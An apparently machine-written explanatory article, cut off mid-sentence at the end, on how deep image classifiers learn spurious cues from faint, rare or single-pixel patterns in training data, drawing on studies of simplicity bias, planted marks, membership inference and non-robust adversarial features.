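# Spurious associations that deep networks learn from small changes in training inputs, and why they are hard to detect

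## How a network comes to rely on a cue nobody intended

A deep neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Engineers collect examples with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match those labels. The resulting rule, which nobody wrote down, may depend on a property with no bearing on the task, such as the grass under a horse or a faint pattern of noise that no person would notice. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. Such rules are hard to find because a network that uses one can still score very well on the usual tests.

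### Training on average loss

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. For one training image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, a coin flip costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training looks for weights w that make the average over all N training images small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ −log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

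Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of images, finds which direction to change each weight to lower the batch's loss, moves all the weights a short step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula does not restrict what the probability may depend on. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show horses, and 90% of the horse pictures have a green background while 10% of the others do. A network that uses the background alone can reduce its average loss from 0.69 to about 0.33. If some part of the horse's anatomy were visible with the same frequencies, a network using that part alone would reach the same loss.

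*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a horse detector that relies on green grass. It may work in Spain, where its training pictures came from, and fail in the snow of Siberia. The green background is a cue, the input property on which the faulty rule relies. The shape of the animal is a core feature, a property that does determine the correct label. The learned link from "green" to "horse" is a spurious association, meaning that it holds in the training data but has no basis in the task. The task, however, depends on what people meant by it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", and the training procedure receives only the images and the labels.

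### Four senses of "small"

A cue can be small in amplitude, changing every pixel value by only a few of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. It can be small in extent, changing only one pixel, perhaps drastically. It can be rare, plainly visible but present in only a handful of training images. Or it can be only weakly associated with the label, like a background that fills half the picture but matches the label only 55% of the time.

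The cues discussed later are small in different senses, so knowing only that a cue is small is not very reassuring. A pattern planted on a handful of training images is rare. A single pixel changed in every training image takes up very little of each image, but it can be perfectly correlated with the label. Camera traces are faint but cover the whole image.

A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separates two of these senses. Each input has just two numbers, a core feature of strength β_c that always agrees with the label and a cue of strength β_s that agrees with it with probability α. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the learned behaviour switches towards the cue when

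β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is zero for a cue that agrees with the label half the time and one for a cue that always agrees. A cue twice as strong as the core feature therefore has to agree in more than 75% of examples to outweigh it, and a cue that agrees less often has to be stronger. In real networks, a cue's strength and its correlation with the label are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how readily a network picks up a shortcut and found that this increased with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

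### How a faint pattern adds up

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, here on a scale from 0 to 1. To add a low-amplitude cue, we choose a random sign sᵢ for each value, plus or minus with equal probability, and add 4/255 with that sign. We use the same signs for every marked image. No value moves by more than four brightness steps, so the change is invisible to the eye.

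Now let a detector multiply each value by its sign sᵢ and add up the results. Treat the pixel values as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Across unmarked images the total then scatters around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9. In a marked image all 3,072 small changes push the total the same way, because each sign multiplies itself, and the total rises by 3,072 × 4/255, or about 48. The separation between marked and unmarked images, in standard deviations, is

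(4/255) × √3,072 / 0.25 ≈ 3.5

With a threshold halfway between the two levels, the detector is wrong on about 4% of images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. For an equally faint pattern at that size, the same formula puts the two levels about 24 standard deviations apart, so the detector makes almost no errors.

Real pixels are not independent, since neighbours resemble each other. These correlations do not change the variance of the total when it is averaged over all choices of random signs, although a particular pattern may be easier or harder to detect. A detector that also compares each pixel with its neighbours can usually improve on 3.5.

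The detector above is given the pattern in advance, but a network has to find it. With enough examples, averaging can recover the pattern. Subtracting the mean of 5,000 unmarked images from the mean of 5,000 marked ones of the same kind gives a difference with a random error of about 0.005 at each value. The pattern's amplitude is 0.016, so nearly every value has the right sign. The first step of gradient descent on a linear detector that starts from zero weights computes this difference. With only 50 marked images, the error is about 0.035, more than twice the amplitude, so the difference contains a very noisy copy of the pattern. A fainter pattern would be even harder to recover from so few examples.

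*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used much the same reasoning to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to make the network err. In a linear model, the combined effect of many tiny changes can grow in proportion to the number of input values, while the largest single change stays fixed. The scatter also grows, as the square root of that number, which is why the separation above grows only as the square root. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on the linear account for deep networks by finding that the line from an image to its altered version crosses many separate linear regions, more than a line in a random direction does. The detector calculation therefore shows that a very simple rule can detect the faint pattern, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given deep network learns such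 a rule.

Experiments on adversarial examples confirm that the visible size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. One of their small networks for handwritten digits misclassified every image after a computed change averaging 0.058, but none after random noise of 0.1. The effect depends on whether the change lies along a direction to which the network's output responds. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found across many datasets and architectures that adversarial changes become easier to construct as the number of input values rises. This fits the square-root arithmetic, but the work leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks.

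### The preference for simple features

Average loss explains why a network can use a cue, but not why it would depend on the cue when a core feature predicts the label equally well or better. The usual explanation for this dependence is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. They built data in which one coordinate separates the two classes with a single cut. In every other coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, which take four cuts to separate. Each coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own. After training, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples to break its tie to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate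 reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

They then repeated the test with images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four well-known architectures reached 100% accuracy, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their outputs. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

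Networks relied on simple features even when these were less accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while the banded ones could give 100%. Networks of several sizes reached only about 95% on test data, even after an extensive search over training settings. Shah and colleagues also proved that training a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all the weight on the simple coordinate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends this kind of proof to another nonlinear setting.

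It is unclear how far simplicity bias carries over to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" for natural ones. Even the digit-and-photograph result is now in some dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied a spectral analysis to the same task, took the top-ranked components as the most important features, and found that networks do generally learn the photограph features. The two results could both hold if networks learn these features but hardly use them in their final predictions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work that finds the bias in networks before any training and credits it with much of their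 ability to handle new data, so it is not simply a defect.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In synthetic data, they raised a cue's availability by scaling it up. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a partly predictive cue is rational. When the less predictive cue was sufficiently more available, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess grew with depth. For wide two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, they derived an approximate rule that the output depends more on the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. By that rule, a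 cue that agrees with the label 60% of the time outweighs a core feature that agrees 90% of the time once the cue is amplified about five times as much. Linear networks do not show this bias. The derivation needs several simplifications, but the same bias appeared in images. A standard network trained on pictures of a circle and a square followed the colour of the larger shape even when that colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

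Amplification here measures the length of a feature's contribution over all input values together, so a faint cue spread over many pixels can be as available, in this sense, as a glaring one in a few. The 4/255 pattern has a length of (4/255) × √3,072, or about 0.87, the same as changing a single colour value by 87% of its full range. In the larger image, the length is about 6.1.

The quantity of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total cost of a rule p is

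cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, D(p) the extra bits per example caused by its errors, and N the number of examples. With few examples L dominates, and a crude background rule is the cheapest. The core rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If, for illustration, the core rule costs 2,000 bits more and saves half a bit per image, the switch comes at 4,000 images.

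Under the same formula, a network with plentiful data will come to rely on a complicated cue if it is highly predictive. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and, in the rightmost column of pixels, one of a bank of random watermarks. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape when those two cues competed, and from digit shape to watermarks when the competing cue was the watermark bank. Over all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but real networks blend features and shift gradually, so it predicts where the switch happens better than how sharp it is. Still, the theory gives reason to doubt that a bigger dataset will by itself remove spurious associations.

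### A visible mark and a diffuse one

Dagaev and colleagues tested whether it matters if a person can see the cue. They trained networks to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In one version of the data, 30% of the training images in each class carried a "local" shortcut, a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In the other version, 30% carried a "global" shortcut, a fixed mask of Gaussian noise for each class, with variance 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 0.05). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then by the earlier arithmetic a mask of this strength separates marked images from unmarked ones by about 11 standard deviations, although people find it hard to see.

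Each shortcut had three test sets. In the congruent set, every image carried the mark of its own class. In the incongruent set, every image carried the mark of the opposite class, and the neutral set had no marks. After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on congruent images and low on incongruent ones for both the line and the noise. Two quite different architectures, ResNet-56 and VGG-11, showed the same pattern.

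A second part of the study gives some idea of how simple the two cues are. The researchers trained a deliberately weak network, with a single layer of four linear filters followed by a classification layer, and recorded how likely it was to misclassify each training image. Using only that likelihood, they could tell marked images from unmarked ones with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise. With a full-sized network, the accuracy was 70% for both, which is no better than calling every image unmarked, since 70% of them were. So a nearly linear network picked up the diffuse noise mask about as easily as the coloured line, though a person would find the line much easier to see.

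Dagaev and colleagues used the weak network's errors as weights when training the full-sized one, so that images on which the weak network made small errors counted for less. The full-sized network then reached similarly high accuracy on all three test sets. The method assumes that all shortcuts are simple. Both of their marks are simple, since a weighted sum of pixels can detect either one. But the watermark bank of Marty and colleagues is a spurious cue that takes a lot of data to learn, and a weak network would probably miss it.

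### Why held-out accuracy misses the cue

The standard check on a trained network is its accuracy on held-out data, examples that the engineers set aside before training. These examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they contain the same cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. According to *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient for general readers on the same work, the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules do well on held-out pictures from the same source, so accuracy doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects, they found that a small standard network had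 learned position.

A network that relies on an unintended cue can be much less accurate when the cue is missing. Dagaev and colleagues trained a network on digits whose colour correlated with their class. It scored 99.90% on held-out coloured digits but 38.41% on ordinary digits. The same architecture trained without the colours scored 99.62% on ordinary digits.

That result might suggest an easy remedy, which is to test on data without the cue. It worked here because every training image had a telling colour, so the network could get by with little knowledge of shape. Matters are different when only some of the training images carry the cue. The network then has to learn other features for the rest, and it can fall back on them whenever the cue is absent. Let q be the share of test images that carry the cue, A₀ the accuracy on images without it (the clean accuracy) and A₁ the accuracy on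 images with it. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × A₀ + q × A₁

If q is zero, the score is the same whether A₁ is 100% or 0%. If one test image in 10,000 carries the cue, A₁ can change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, while chance variation in a test of 10,000 images at 95% accuracy is about 0.2 points.

The 30% experiment supports this. Reweighting the training images greatly improved accuracy on incongruent images but barely changed it on neutral ones, so the two networks would have seemed nearly equal if tested only on neutral images. The incongruent set revealed the difference because it paired each mark with the wrong class. Dagaev and colleagues could build that set only because they had chosen the marks.

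## A pattern added to a handful of training images

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images of one class and tested how many marked images it took before the trained network responded to the pattern. A network might ignore a cue that appears on only three training images out of 60,000, because the cue has very little effect on the average loss and the rest of each picture usually predicts the label anyway.

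### The marks and the score

The researchers used the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each dataset has ten classes, with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 60,000 in each of the other two. In each dataset, they chose a target class, such as the zeros in MNIST, and added the same pattern to randomly chosen training images from that class, leaving their correct labels unchanged. They marked 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In CIFAR-10 the largest number was 1,000. They trained five networks from different random seeds for each setting and repeated the experiment with a second target class.

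The researchers used seven patterns. Three were small local marks of increasing strength. Another three were noise covering the whole image, with each pixel's value drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where 1 is full brightness. They generated each noise pattern once and reused it unchanged. The seventh pattern was meant for MNIST images of the digit zero and resembled the core feature of the digit one. After adding a pattern, they lowered any pixel value above 1 to 1.

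Their measure of what a network had learned is the spurious score. It is the share of test images x for which

f(x + cue) − f(x) > ε

where f is the probability that the network gives to the target class, and x + cue is the same image with the pattern added. The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 here. An image counts if the pattern raises its probability of being a zero from 1% to 12%, even though the network may still label it a seven. Test images that really are zeros usually have a probability near 1 already and cannot rise by 0.1, so in practice the score has a ceiling of about 90%.

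### How few marked images it takes

Adding the strongest noise pattern to three training images, compared with none, significantly raised the spurious score in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases a single image was enough. Three images are 0.005% of the MNIST training set. The networks also learned to associate the pattern shaped like the digit one with the class zero, so networks can learn a spurious cue even when it overlaps with the core feature of another class. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though training randomly shifted each image by up to four pixels and mirrored about half of them, which changed the pattern's position.

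The marked images also changed the network's weights. Yang and colleagues plotted the largest weight leading out of each input pixel for a network trained on MNIST with the strongest small mark, which sits in the top left corner. The corner pixels had no importance without marked images, but their weights grew as the number of marked images rose from 10 to 100 to 2,000.

Accuracy on unmarked test images gave little sign of any of this. Across all these networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. It varied more on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.9% to 90.3%, but that range includes networks trained after the researchers had marked 5,000 of the 6,000 images in the target class.

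They also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test image from the other nine classes. This accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. The paper gives that range as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, which is too low. Ten to 100 images are 0.017% to 0.17% of a 60,000-image training set, and 0.02% to 0.2% of CIFAR-10's. These shares are still very small, but they are larger than the one to three images that move the spurious score. Between these two ranges, the pattern mostly shifts probability towards the target class without changing the predicted label.

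### Rare, but not faint

The pattern that needed only one to three images was very strong. Yang and colleagues measured each pattern by the average length of the change it made to a test image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise pattern had a length of 23.20, which is a root-mean-square change of about 107 of the 255 brightness steps across the image's 3,072 colour values. The invisible 4/255 pattern from the previous section has a length of 0.87. Even the weakest of the three noise patterns changed the values by about 36 steps.

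Strength also complicates the finding that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily than local ones. The noise patterns generally got higher scores than the small marks, but on CIFAR-10 every noise pattern was also stronger than every small mark. The marks had lengths of 0.84, 2.57 and 4.34, and the noise patterns had lengths of 7.72, 14.54 and 23.20. Across the seven patterns, average length and average spurious score correlated at 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. This fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks rely on features with larger amplification, but it doesn't show whether spreading a pattern out makes it easier to learn when its length stays the same.

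Networks trained without any marked images also reacted to the patterns. They were less accurate on marked test images than on clean ones, most clearly with the strongest noise, unsurprisingly, since it covers much of the picture. The evidence for learning is therefore the rise in the score above this baseline. The score helps because it counts only movement towards the target class, but it doesn't distinguish between a network that has learned one particular noise mask and one that has learned a cruder rule, that any picture full of static belongs to the target class. Testing with a second mask, drawn in the same way but absent from training, would separate the two.

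Results for the small marks depended heavily on the type of network. A fully connected network, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, needed somewhat more. On CIFAR-10, ResNets and VGG-16 failed to learn the association with small marks from so few examples. However, Dagaev and colleagues found that networks from the same two families readily learned a three-pixel line when 30% of the training images had one.

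Yang and colleagues suggested that networks which respond strongly to a few pixels are more susceptible to small marks. They tested this by blacking out random pixels, but their measurements suggest the opposite. The fully connected networks, which were the most susceptible, still gave the correct digit a probability of around 0.9 with half of the non-black pixels gone, and the other types of network lost more. The datasets may explain part of the difference in susceptibility, because the corner of an MNIST picture is almost always black, so a mark there stands out, while the corner of a photograph can contain anything.

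The number of weights did not predict susceptibility. VGG-16 has 134 million of them and was slightly less affected than ResNet-20, which has 270,000.

### One letter in one image

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, ran a similar test at the same time, with a control that addresses part of the baseline problem. They placed a five-by-five-pixel letter near the top left corner of a single training image. After training, they compared the network's response to that letter with its response to random pixel patches in the same place. If the network were merely sensitive to clutter in that corner, it should react to both.

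The experiments used 100 randomly chosen images from each dataset. In the largest effect on MNIST, the average probability of the marked image's class was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with a random patch. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-10 were 0.72 and 0.66. For some images, the letter had no such effect, or the random patch gave the higher probability. Retraining with another random seed could also reverse the difference. A network can therefore learn a cue from one image, but the effect is typically small and does not always appear.

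Adding the letter can make an image far more influential in training, even if the network could already classify the image without it. Hartley and Tsaftaris measured self-influence, which estimates how much training on an image affects the network's prediction for that same image. The MNIST image with the lowest self-influence had a value of 1.0 × 10⁻¹³, so the network could learn to classify it from other digits. With the letter added, its value was 7.5 × 10⁴, about the same as for the most influential image in the dataset when that image also had the letter. They suggest that the letter makes the image trivially separable from all others, and that the network learns to use the letter early in training.

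Networks still responded to the letter when trained with common safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), data augmentation or batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers). Stopping training early did not help either. The average effect on CIFAR-10 was larger with these methods, but Hartley and Tsaftaris averaged only over images with a positive effect, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often networks learn the letter.

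### Autumn, dim light and grass

The next test used the contexts of photographs as cues, rather than patterns designed to stand out. NICO++ is a collection of photographs in sixty classes, each taken in one of six contexts such as autumn, grass or dim light. Yang and colleagues removed every picture with a given context from the training data, then put back a few pictures of one class in that context. For example, the only autumn scenes might be ten photographs of aeroplanes. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and fine-tuned it for twenty epochs (passes through the training data). They then tested it on pictures of the other classes in that context and counted how many it assigned to the class they had put back.

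In five of nine such trials, ten pictures were enough for a statistically significant increase over networks trained with none. Chance alone would give fewer than one such result in nine at the usual 5% level. In all the trials with dim light and grass, the increase was significant by 100 pictures. The paper describes ten pictures as less than 0.02% of the training data, but only 70% of the 55,838 images, or about 39,000, were used for training, so the share is 0.026%. Removing the context makes it slightly larger.

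This is the more persuasive part of the study for anyone concerned with real photographs, because the pictures are full-sized, the network is standard, and autumn scenes vary from one picture to the next, unlike a fixed pattern of pixels. Still, four of the nine trials showed no statistically significant effect with ten pictures, and a statistically significant increase in errors may still be small.

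### Why the response rises so steeply

Yang and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each input has a core part, centred at one of two opposite points depending on the class, and a separate cue part, centred at zero except in a fraction γ of the +1 examples, which carry the cue. Both parts include random noise. The learner is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the labels by minimising the squared error plus a weight decay penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

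Let a be the length of the core feature and c the length of the cue, with scatter of variance v and u around them. Adding the cue to an input raises the fitted output by an amount D. For small γ, solving the model's equations gives approximately

D ≈ (v + λ)/(a² + v + λ) × (γR/2)/(1 + γR/2), where R = c²/(u + λ)

In the paper, the first denominator of this approximation has c² instead of a², apparently by mistake, since the paper's own equations lead to the form above.

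Without a penalty, R is the cue's signal-to-noise ratio, which is its squared length divided by the variance of the scatter around it. The second factor is zero when no example carries the cue, rises steeply if R is large, and then levels off. It reaches half its maximum at γ = 2/R. With R = 500, that means 0.4% of the class carries the cue, or 24 images out of 6,000.

Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at zero frequency, but the rise is continuous, though steep. In a linear model, the cue moves every input by the same amount, so the spurious score can only be 0 or 1. It flips when D crosses the threshold because of how the score is defined.

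The first factor explains why a network would use a rare cue at all. It measures the scatter around the core feature relative to that feature's strength. The network gives the cue weight because the cue accounts for some of the error that the core feature leaves. If the core feature predicted the labels perfectly and there were no penalty, the factor would be zero and the network would give the cue no weight, however strong the cue was.

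The formula also gives a rough idea of how much the effect depends on the strength of the pattern. For the strongest noise pattern on CIFAR-10, which has a length of 23.20, and the pixel scatter of 0.25 assumed in the previous section, R is about 8,600, and D reaches half its maximum with about one marked image in a class of 5,000. For the invisible 4/255 pattern, R is about 12, and D reaches half its maximum with roughly 800 marked images. Real pixels are not independent, deep networks are not linear, and the model assumes unlimited data, so these numbers indicate only scale. Still, they suggest that the "one to three images" result would not carry over to an invisible pattern. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the analysis extends to neural networks.

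### Attempts to suppress or remove the association

In the model, anything that lowers R should weaken a rare association. Weight decay lowers R through λ, and so does adding random noise to the training inputs, because noise of variance λ changes the fitted rule in exactly the same way as a penalty of λ. Both also weaken the core feature, which increases the first factor. If R is so large that D has already levelled off, a mild penalty can therefore raise D. This agrees with the paper's finding that weight decay helps only in some ranges of the parameters.

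In real networks, Yang and colleagues found that both methods lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked test images. At a well-chosen strength, they reduced accuracy on clean images only a little. Neither removed the association completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not weaken the association without also reducing test accuracy. Changing the optimiser made little difference, although networks trained with Adam were slightly more susceptible than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

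Choosing the penalty's strength is harder in practice than in the experiment. The researchers knew the pattern, so they could plot the spurious score for each setting. An engineer who does not know the cue sees only clean accuracy, which the cue barely affects. Reducing reliance on the cue may also worsen performance on data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses linear regression with a similar penalty and proves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test loss. That analysis concerns widespread cues, for which the trade-off matters much more than for a cue on three images.

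If the engineer instead knows which training images carried the cue, retraining from scratch without them would solve the problem, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which give people a right to have their data deleted, have led researchers to look for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained network with less computation. Yang and colleagues tried two such methods on networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern from 3 to 100 images. The first, incremental retraining, continued training on the remaining images for another 70 epochs, as many as in the original training. The second used group influence functions, which estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted images and adjust the weights to match.

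Neither incremental retraining nor influence functions worked. The spurious scores changed little on all three datasets. Incremental retraining may have failed because the remaining images do not contain the pattern, so nothing in their loss penalises the network for responding to it. Earlier work had already found influence function estimates unreliable in deep networks. Any deletion method could be tested in the same way, by marking some training images, using the method to delete them and checking whether the network still reacts to the mark.

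Marking images and then testing for the mark is close to how attackers plant a trigger. However, attack studies often mark a fixed 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, so they do not show how few marked images are enough to produce the effect.

### What a rare cue reveals about the training data

If a network responds to a cue that appeared in only a few training images, someone who tests for that response may learn that those images were in the training set. Yang and colleagues cite an example from *Stolen Memories* (2019), in which Leino and Fredrikson trained a network to recognise faces. One training photograph showed Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, against a distinctive pink background. Leino and Fredrikson produced heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the answer "Tony Blair". The maps highlighted his face in three test photographs, but the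 background in the training photograph.

Yang and colleagues write that this network gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for all images with pink backgrounds. The heat maps are not enough to establish this, since they cover only one picture with such a background. Leino and Fredrikson concluded more narrowly that when a network classifies a picture by a feature that has no predictive value in general, this is evidence that the picture was in its training data. They used this idea to build an attack for someone with access to the network's weights.

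A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a network was trained on a given example. In the common version that Yang and colleagues ran, the attacker trains a "shadow" network on similar data, learns how its outputs differ between images it was trained on and other images, and uses those differences to classify images by the target network's outputs. When few training images were marked, the attack was generally more accurate on marked images than on images overall. This was true even in some cases where the pattern had not reduced the network's accuracy on marked test images.

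The evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers put the marks on images in the target network's training set. If the score for marked images covers only these, it is a hit rate that ignores false alarms, and an attacker who said every image was in the training set would score 100%. Leino and Fredrikson had already warned against judging attacks by hit rate for this reason. The target network also learned from only about a quarter of each dataset, so the same number of marked images made up roughly four times as large a share of its training data as in the main experiment.

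Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, called this evaluation suboptimal and used a stronger attack on more realistic data. For each image, their attacker trains many shadow networks, half with the image and half without it, and checks which half the target network's confidence on that image resembles. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the attack identified 30.9% of the training images in the most exposed group and 3.1% in a group where the usual association held, which is hardly better than guessing. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 4.6% and 0.27% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

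These results extend the privacy concern beyond images that carry a rare cue, though they do not replicate the earlier test. The exposed images in Waterbirds belong to small groups on which the network does worst, such as waterbirds over land, where the common association gives the wrong answer. A network that cannot classify such a picture by its background may have to memorise it. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found that two methods for reducing reliance on the background improved accuracy for the worst group but left its exposure about the same, at 31.1% and 33.2%. The gap between groups was absent in a set of satellite images with 62 classes but appeared when the researchers merged these into four.

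Hospitals remove patients' names from X-ray films before sharing them, but occasionally miss one. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* that networks can memorise a name or an identity number from one training image, and that this is more likely when the feature is an instance of a rare concept. Their test for memorisation doesn't require access to the training data, but the person running it has to know which name to look for.

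Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example can change the probability of any resulting network by much. This guarantee holds even when the cue is unknown, but it weakens as more images share the cue, and the noise can lower accuracy considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CelebA, stricter settings protected the most exposed group better but lowered accuracy. On Waterbirds, where they had to train the network from scratch, the exposure did not change significantly.

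## Faint noise or one changed pixel in every training image

A network may learn very little besides a cue that appears in every training image, even if the cue is too faint or too small for a person to notice. This is less likely if only a few images carry the cue, because the network still has to learn from the rest.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started with a ResNet-50 that they had trained normally on CIFAR-10. For each training image x they chose a target class t and searched for a slightly altered image x′ that the network would assign to t:

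minimise L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the network's loss for the label t, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the length of the change. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss and pulls the image back if it has moved farther than ε from the original. They ran 100 steps with ε = 0.5, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and relabelled each altered image as its target class. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels.

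They trained networks from scratch on these pictures and tested them on normal test images with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the target classes at random and 43.7% when they had given every picture the label of the next class in the list. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with shifted labels and 96.6% with the original data.

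The training set with shifted labels is the harder test. In it, every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a deer. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every test deer a dog. To label deer correctly, a network has to use something that the altered cats share with real deer, and the only candidate is the faint change.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a definition of features for two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if

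E[y × f(x)] > 0

so that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst allowed small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a change too small to see can reverse its correlation with the correct label. Training to minimise average loss favours neither robust nor non-robust features, so the network uses both.

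The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, using adversarial training. Each step of this method alters the images, within a fixed limit, to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The resulting network depends much less on non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of such a network responded to it as to the original image. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly accurate on both normal and adversarially altered test images. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them did well on normal images but had almost no resistance to altered ones. A network's dependence on faint signals therefore comes partly from its data, not only from its architecture or training method.

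### Spurious, or real but invisible?

Ilyas and colleagues regard these faint signals as real properties of the data that people happen not to see. Several researchers tested this claim in a discussion that the online journal Distill published in August 2019.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images might contain faint traces of visible features. For example, a search that pushes a picture of a dog towards "aeroplane" may make it slightly bluer, and blue is a visible feature of pictures of the sky. Goh took ten features from a linear model that provably withstands small changes and trained a classifier on those features alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing,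 robust features account for at least a quarter of the network's accuracy with random targets. With shifted labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage in that case and judged it plausible that non-robust features explain most of the result.

Another reply, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial changes contain no useful signal. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more as a reference group. For each image, the search then minimised

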